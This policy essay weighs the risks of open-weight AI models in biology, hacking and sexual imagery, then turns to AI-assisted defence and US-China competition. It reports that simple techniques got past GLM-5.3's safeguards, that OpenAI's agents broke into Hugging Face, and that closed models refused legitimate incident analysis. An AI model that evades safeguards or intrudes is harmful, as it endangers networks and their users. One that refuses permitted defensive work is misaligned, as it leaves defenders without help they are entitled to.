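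The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran between June and August 2025, reported in "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish.

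The trial is weaker evidence that AI didn't help at all. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the difference was close to statistically significant for growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the control group. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6 times. So few people completed the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

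The results are also old. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3 was among the leading closed models of June 2025, with a score of 147, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 had passed it by January 2026. The trial is therefore rough evidence of what novices could have done with the open models available at the beginning of 2026. No comparable trial has tested the much better models that have come out since, so this one doesn't prove that current open models are safe.

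Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with it. "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" (2025) describes how Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a copy to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. Even that copy did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI didn't consider highly dangerous in either subject. Zhang reports that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and released it.

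This was a sensible way to test an open model, because the danger depends on the version an attacker could make rather than the one the developer publishes. The release is also a clear example of the accumulation problem. OpenAI could justify it by citing the models DeepSeek and Moonshot had already released, and the next company can add OpenAI's model to that list.

Government evaluators have published much less about what newer open models can do in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. It did not check whether the answers were correct. It also did not test versions of the model with the refusals removed, so a determined user could get at least as much from the model as these results show. The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's more capable Kimi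 K3 covered only hacking.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a state weapons programme with moderate resources, according to Zhang. If open models follow four to eight months behind, they will reach the abilities that worried these companies, and people will be able to run them without the safeguards. Failure to rule out a risk isn't evidence that the risk is real, and nobody has shown that any open model has helped to make a biological weapon. But researchers can't currently say whether open models would increase the probability of a biological attack by only a small amount, and even a small increase is worth taking seriously because an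 attack could kill a very large number of people.

### Hacking

The evidence about hacking is much more recent, and it became more worrying during 2026. The British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. They found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. When asked to write exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so for about 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since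 published the weights.

GLM-5.3, launched the next month, could take full control. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Kumari reports that it produced a complete exploit for the Chrome flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, and that Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56. In April, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with only 20 minutes of a person's attention.

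Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these results, but other testers broadly agree with it. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. The security firm Irregular got the same result, although the model still trailed the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's skill at developing exploits at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

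These models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. An attacker who fails nine times out of ten can afford to try again. But a failed attempt on a real network may set off an alarm, and the simulated one had no alarms or defenders. UK AISI and CAISI say that Kimi K3's success shows it can attack small, poorly defended networks once given a way in. That ability is a danger to a dentist's office or a local council, but the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

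Most recorded cases of serious hacking with AI involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and left most of the work to the model. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from a closed-model developer's agents, although no criminal was involved.

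The best-known case with an open model is more modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software, later named LameHug, that used Alibaba's open Qwen model to write its commands. The software used a copy of Qwen on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have blocked its access. Some criminals don't seem to care whether a model is open or closed. In 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that one hacking chatbot sold under the name WormGPT ran on xAI's closed Grok and another ran on Mistral's open Mixtral.

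These cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous. Anthropic knew about the attacks because it could read the conversations. If the same people had used an open model on their own computers, investigators would have had to infer from the damage that AI was involved, and might never have learned which model it was. Attackers also had good reason to prefer closed models in 2025, because those were better. That reason is weaker now, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how to use GLM-5.2. Those discussions don't establish that anyone has used it in an attack, and the tests of GLM-5.3 are stronger evidence of what is possible than of what criminals are doing. Defenders can use the same models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself in July, as The Next Web's *Open-weight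 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports.

### Sexual images

The most clearly documented harm from open models is fake sexual images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and other researchers, say that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The IWF, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its count doesn't show how many came from open models.

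Adults are victims as well. In their 2025 study "Deepfakes on Demand", Will Hawkins and two colleagues at Oxford found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image generators that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded these versions almost 15 million times in total. Women were the subjects of 96% of the versions, and many were openly intended for making sexual images. People could already make fake pornography with photo-editing software, but the skill and time it took limited the number of victims. By Kapoor and colleagues' test, the marginal risk is large.

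Closed models can cause the same kind of harm when their developers are careless. Around New Year 2026, users of X asked xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Few open models are likely to have caused so much harm so quickly, because Grok was built into a social network with hundreds of millions of users. But xAI was able to restrict the feature within weeks, after governments threatened to act.

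Nobody can withdraw an open image generator once other people have copied it. In August 2024 the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from its page on Hugging Face, eight months after Stanford researchers reported that the dataset used to train it contained images of child abuse. Other people had already copied the model, and it remains in use. Stricter tests for the next frontier language model would do little about this problem, because the programs that offenders use are small, several years old and already on their computers.

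## Can AI-assisted defence offset misuse?

Andreessen's fourth point, that governments and companies should use AI to defend against misuse, relies on the assumption that whatever helps attackers can also help defenders. That is true of most hacking skills, but one side may gain more from a model than the other. Much depends on how quickly defenders can turn a model's output into protection, and patching a web browser is far quicker than developing a vaccine.

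### Finding flaws before attackers do

The best theoretical case for Andreessen's view comes from a paper that predates today's AI, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In it, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. One of their measures of the offence-defence balance is how well an attacker does at a given ratio of attacker to defender effort. They found that the balance can shift as both sides put in more effort, even if the ratio stays the same.

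Suppose a program contains 100 undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with A × (1 − D/100) usable flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9, because the defender will probably have found only one of the attacker's 10. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. Beyond that point, more effort on both sides helps the defender. If each side finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

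In this model, better tools have the same effect as more effort. AI that makes flaws easier to find should therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders can find most of the flaws in their own software. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders would do better still if automated tools tended to lead both sides to the same flaws. They don't expect this pattern in every conflict. In a missile attack on a ship, for example, the attacker probably keeps gaining as both sides fire more missiles, because some of the attacker's missiles always get through and the ship can't fill the sky with interceptors.

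The software result depends on the assumptions that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. If defenders had found all 100 flaws but fixed only 12, an attacker who also found all 100 could still use the other 88.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the theory is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A large software company will, but a dentist's office may have nobody responsible for security.

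*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that working out whether attackers or defenders are ahead probably isn't very useful, since the aim is to help defenders either way. That is good advice for someone deciding which security tools to build, but someone deciding whether to release a model's weights still needs to know which side would gain more from them.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

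DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automated defence in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that found and repaired flaws in C and Java programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the contest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for using their models in the final.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems in the final found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semi-finals a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% patched. The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in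 C. That is a serious gap, because much of the world's basic software, including most operating systems, is written in C.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be just proving that a flaw was real rather than fixing it. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the total spending as $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that the teams patched. One system working alone would have cost less, because the teams duplicated one another's work. Even $6,600 is cheap for fixing a serious flaw in software that hospitals use.

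Anthropic started a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave its unreleased model Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. They found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic has since added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

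Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, but repairs have fallen far behind the findings. The table compares the Cloud Security Alliance's figures for May with the November update of Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
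| Flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the backlog almost tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported six to seven new flaws for every one it knew had been patched.

Most of the delay comes from people's limited time. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a report, design a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws were taking two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already sorting through large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic also thinks it doesn't know about some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

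Outsiders have doubts about the numbers. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own public ledger in September and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The headline counts of serious flaws are therefore probably too high.

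Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is a little evidence for the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would help defenders, though 18 is a small share of the more than 2,700 in the ledger.

Companies that repair their own code work much faster than volunteers. Claude Security scans a company's programs and suggests fixes, and its customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could already buy access to. For now, paying people to maintain open-source projects would probably improve security more than a new model that finds more flaws.

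A patch also protects a system only once it is installed. Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The infected trusts were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report examined flaws that attackers were exploiting in equipment such as the gateways employees use to log in from home. Organisations fully fixed only 54% of these flaws over the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

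AI makes the delay between publishing a fix and installing it more dangerous, because GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn a published fix for Firefox into a working attack. Firefox updates itself, so most of its users are exposed only briefly, but a hospital scanner that runs on a ten-year-old computer may never be updated.

### Partnerships with OpenAI and with governments

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for defenders. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, it said it would use Daybreak to widen access and relax those limits. Glasswing's record suggests judging such a programme by how many flaws its members repair, since giving them access is easier than getting flaws repaired.

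Governments have also tested companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements for such testing with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This kind of testing protects people from faults in the AI product, but it doesn't protect the hospital with the old scanner.

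### What happened when Hugging Face asked closed models for help

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed models hindered the defence. Supporters of open weights have often stressed this point.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how AI helped the company detect and investigate an intrusion. A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts first noticed the intrusion. Staff then tried to use leading closed models to reconstruct the intruder's activity from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the models' commercial services blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own servers, and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days.

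Some retellings exaggerated the story slightly. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's account mentions the model only for the analysis that followed. The closed models also didn't refuse everything. In a longer report later that month, Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

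David Sacks concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models are the fastest way to give them to everyone. His business depends on open models, but that doesn't make him wrong. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

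Vetted access to closed models would probably have dealt with the refusals. By May, Anthropic had started a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking. OpenAI (2026) brought Hugging Face into its own trusted-access programme in late July, after the attack, when Hugging Face had already begun its analysis with open models. If OpenAI was willing to grant access then, it could have done so in June.

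Vetted access would have left other problems, though. The log referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face avoided sending them to anyone by running GLM-5.2 itself. It also didn't know yet whose model was attacking it, and if it had asked OpenAI for help, it would have given its evidence to the company responsible. Vetting also helps only organisations that apply before they need it. A small firm may first learn that these programmes exist when a model refuses to help during a break-in.

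The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable open model, but much weaker evidence for releasing the most capable ones. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking, yet good enough to make sense of the log. Working out what an intruder did generally takes less skill than inventing the attack, so defenders can get much of this benefit from models that add little to what attackers can already do. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but most of them would find this harder than Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting AI models.

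### Why biology is harder to defend

Anthropic refused to sign the July letter on open weights, and a few days later it published a statement by Amodei explaining why. He doubts that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and his main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and wants models tested before release to settle the question.

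COVID-19 is good evidence for his point about defence. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after a trial with about 30,000 people. At the end of 2021, about four in ten people in the world still hadn't had a dose of any COVID vaccine. Better AI could have saved almost no time on the design. It might help with manufacturing, but a trial takes months because researchers have to wait and see who falls ill.

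Having a better model than the attacker may not help a defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

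Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their model suggests why defending against them differs from defending software. Defenders of software eventually win because they can cover every weak point, and a company can copy a patch to a billion machines almost for free. But a vaccine usually covers one disease, someone has to make and deliver every dose, and an attacker can choose a different disease.

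The other half of Amodei's argument, that AI will make such an attack quick and easy, is less certain. The 2025 trial with novices found no evidence of this, but it tested much weaker models than today's.

The best replies to Amodei don't depend on vaccines. One is to stop attackers from getting the materials. Most laboratories buy DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. AI threatens this defence and can also strengthen it. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They worked with the software's developers on an update, after which it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. (The team made none of these proteins, so "likely to work" is a computer's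 prediction.)

Screening DNA orders works badly if some suppliers don't do it properly. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A 2024 American policy required screening only for purchases made with federal research money, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A law covering every supplier would be a cheap improvement, and accelerationists seem to have little reason to object, since it would regulate DNA sales and not AI developers.

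Cleaner indoor air could slow an outbreak whatever virus caused it. Vitalik Buterin recommended air filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light in his 2023 reply to Andreessen. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the pandemic and found that pupils in rooms with mechanical ventilation had about a 74% lower risk of infection. The schools weren't chosen at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. There is no reason to think ventilation would fail against an engineered respiratory virus.

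Early detection would give other defences more time to work. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage and look for anything unfamiliar that is spreading. If infections double every three days, an outbreak discovered three weeks sooner has doubled seven fewer times and is 128 times smaller. Health officials might then contain it by tracing and isolating those infected, which is hopeless once a million people are infected. AI can help identify suspicious sequences, but people still have to collect the samples and act on the warnings.

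These measures are a better answer to Amodei than a promise of faster vaccines, but they are mostly slow, physical work. Fitting filters in schools, offices and trains would take many years, and a better language model wouldn't speed that up much. Anyone who relies on these measures to make open release safe therefore has a reason to want dangerous biological capabilities to spread more slowly, so that the filters are in place first.

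### Fraud, fake images and the need for a head start

Some misuse doesn't involve a flaw that anyone can patch. Of these cases, fraud is one of the easier ones to defend against, because banks can delay a suspicious payment. Mythos Preview helped one of Anthropic's partner banks stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank can check every payment this way without customers having to install anything. People who get a call in a relative's cloned voice have much less protection.

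Andreessen proposes countering fake videos by putting cryptographic signatures on real ones, which would help a politician prove that a recording was false. It would do little for a woman whose classmates are sharing a fake sexual image of her, because the image humiliates her even if they know it is fake. AI can help platforms find and remove such images, but only after somebody has made them.

So Andreessen's fourth point is a good answer to some kinds of fraud and to attacks on software that its owners repair and update quickly, but not to attacks on neglected equipment unless someone pays to replace it. Defence comes too late for sexual images, and for engineered pandemics it depends on systems that governments have hardly begun to build.

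Even for software, defenders have relied on a head start. Mozilla could repair Firefox before criminals had a comparable model because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. About four months after Glasswing began, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, as the third point of Andreessen's plan would have encouraged, attackers and defenders would have started looking for those flaws on the same day.

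## Does competition with China require speed and open release?

Supporters of Andreessen's plan usually defend both speed and open release by saying that America is in a race with China. They often treat three separate claims as one: that the United States must build the most powerful model first, that the world should run on American models, and that rules on American developers would let China take the lead. A policy that helps with one of these concerns can make another worse. Publishing Mythos Preview's weights, for example, would also have given them to Chinese developers.

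### Building the most powerful model first

Dario Amodei has made the strongest version of this argument. In the statement Anthropic published after the open-weights letter, he writes that he is most afraid of an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than America's. Such a government might use that AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply than it can today. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind. He adds that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's army and security services.

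Anyone who accepts this argument should want American companies to keep their best weights private. The value of a lead also depends on how quickly armies can use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about factories applies here too, since a military may need years to build a new model into its weapons and planning. If so, a six-month lead matters little by itself, but it would matter a great deal if AI could soon improve itself so fast that a short lead became permanent. Amodei takes that possibility seriously, and it gives him a reason to want both America to be first and companies to slow down.

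It is also unclear whether China's government is trying to win the same race. *Two Loops*, a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which advises Congress, says Chinese policy uses the term "general AI" for systems that serve goals such as raising factory output. American companies talk more about matching or beating people at every mental task. But not all Chinese developers share their government's priorities. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for human-level general intelligence.

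### Getting the world to use American models

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), so hardly anyone can run the model at home. In blind tests of code for web pages, developers rated it above every rival, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. These tests covered only one kind of programming, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work.

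Within a week, the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems and that the government could sanction the companies responsible (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). He also suggested pressuring companies that use Chinese AI, saying "You can't use counterfeit goods" (OODA Loop, *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*).

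Jensen Huang replied that American companies should be free to use Chinese models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta, president of the programming company Replit, welcoming the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Nearly 200 startups also wrote to the government to oppose restrictions. Amodei opposed a ban too, arguing that legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model. A much narrower order that became public in October barred DeepSeek from the systems of civilian federal agencies.

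The fullest case for worrying about dependence is in a 20 November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

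The committees have good evidence that Chinese models are already popular. According to Uren's (2026) summary, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The best American open model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

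The committees studied three companies in detail. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It also uses them to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the model. DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 families of Chinese models, which is its threshold for significant use. It could need up to six months to replace one that is part of a larger system, but it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

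The Huawei comparison doesn't fit DoorDash's answer well, because carriers had to replace physical equipment across the country. A Chinese developer also can't switch off a model that Airbnb runs on American servers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with any Chinese developer and haven't paid one. The chairmen have a stronger point when they say that people can rename a model and build it into other products, because a company that doesn't know it is using a model can't replace it.

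Dependence could still develop later. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American customers would keep their old copies but lose the improvements. Anysphere has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. (SpaceX, which bought the company in August, also has its own Grok models to promote.)

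The evidence that Chinese models endanger the companies using them is weaker. Independent researchers found that some of the models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects, which is a good reason to test code before using it. Uren finds the committees "a bit handwavy" about other hidden risks, and notes that DoorDash already treats everything the models produce as untrusted. The chairmen also cite reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Those reports are a serious warning about open weights, but stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not prevent such attacks.

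The popularity of Chinese models is the best argument for American open release. Customers who want a cheap model they can adapt will not switch to an expensive closed one, so American companies have to offer good open models to win their business. But they don't have to release their best ones. A new open American model that only matched Kimi K3 would attract customers while giving Chinese developers little they didn't already have, and no one would need to build the next frontier model faster to release it.

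### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones with far less computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts America's AI computing power at about 16 times China's. From that gap alone, researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind, but they are about six and a half.

American officials and companies attribute much of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and any reasoning it shows. This takes much less computing power than discovering the same methods from scratch. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. In September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their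 government's knowledge. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as having four times as many chips would.

That estimate is uncertain, because good engineering could also explain why Chinese models are better than expected given their developers' chips. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for getting more out of fewer chips, and several Chinese companies dispute that they owe their progress to distillation. The House chairmen clearly think distillation works, since they want to give American developers of open models lawful access to frontier models for training.

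If distillation matters as much as American officials believe, it weakens the argument that America can't slow down. A company that learns by copying a stronger model can nearly match it but can't easily overtake it. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese rivals would soon have less to copy and would have to make more of the advances with their own chips.

Chip controls help explain why there is a gap. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling those machines to China. China can't make enough fast memory either. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they get the most computing power by renting chips in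 foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

Huang, by contrast, says that chip controls have failed, and that America should sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Trump has similarly said that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". This is a serious argument about the long run, since Huawei benefits when its Chinese customers can't buy from Nvidia. However, when Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect its own chip industry. Selling more chips therefore may not keep China dependent on American ones. Selling more also fits poorly with the argument for speed. David Sacks said that "every month counts" because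 America's lead was so short, but as the White House's AI adviser he pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

The dispute intensified in November 2026, when a House committee chairman released licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that the records showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia's chips, had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang briefly resigned, partly because of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

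On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through foreign data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. House leaders of both parties support adding chip limits to the annual defence bill.

There are early signs that tighter limits work. Z.ai (Zhipu) has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. But American companies also made distillation harder that autumn, so nobody can yet say which change matters more.

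### Would rules at home hand China the lead?

Trump has long argued that regulation would slow American companies down and help China lead. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argues more carefully that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

By that measure, most proposed rules would shorten the lead very little. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident within 15 days takes some employees' time but hardly delays a model. If the government's 30-day access period delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead, though the developer could train its next model in the meantime. But Chinese developers might catch up during a one-year halt in training.

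Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a simple model to show why even the leader of a race may neglect safety. In "Racing to the Precipice", first published in 2013, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. In the version used here, each team gets a random ability and chooses a level of safety, both between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

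A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A safe victory is worth less to the losers the more the teams dislike one another, which the paper calls enmity. Its value to them ranges from 1 with no enmity, the same as winning, to 0 with full enmity, the same as a disaster.

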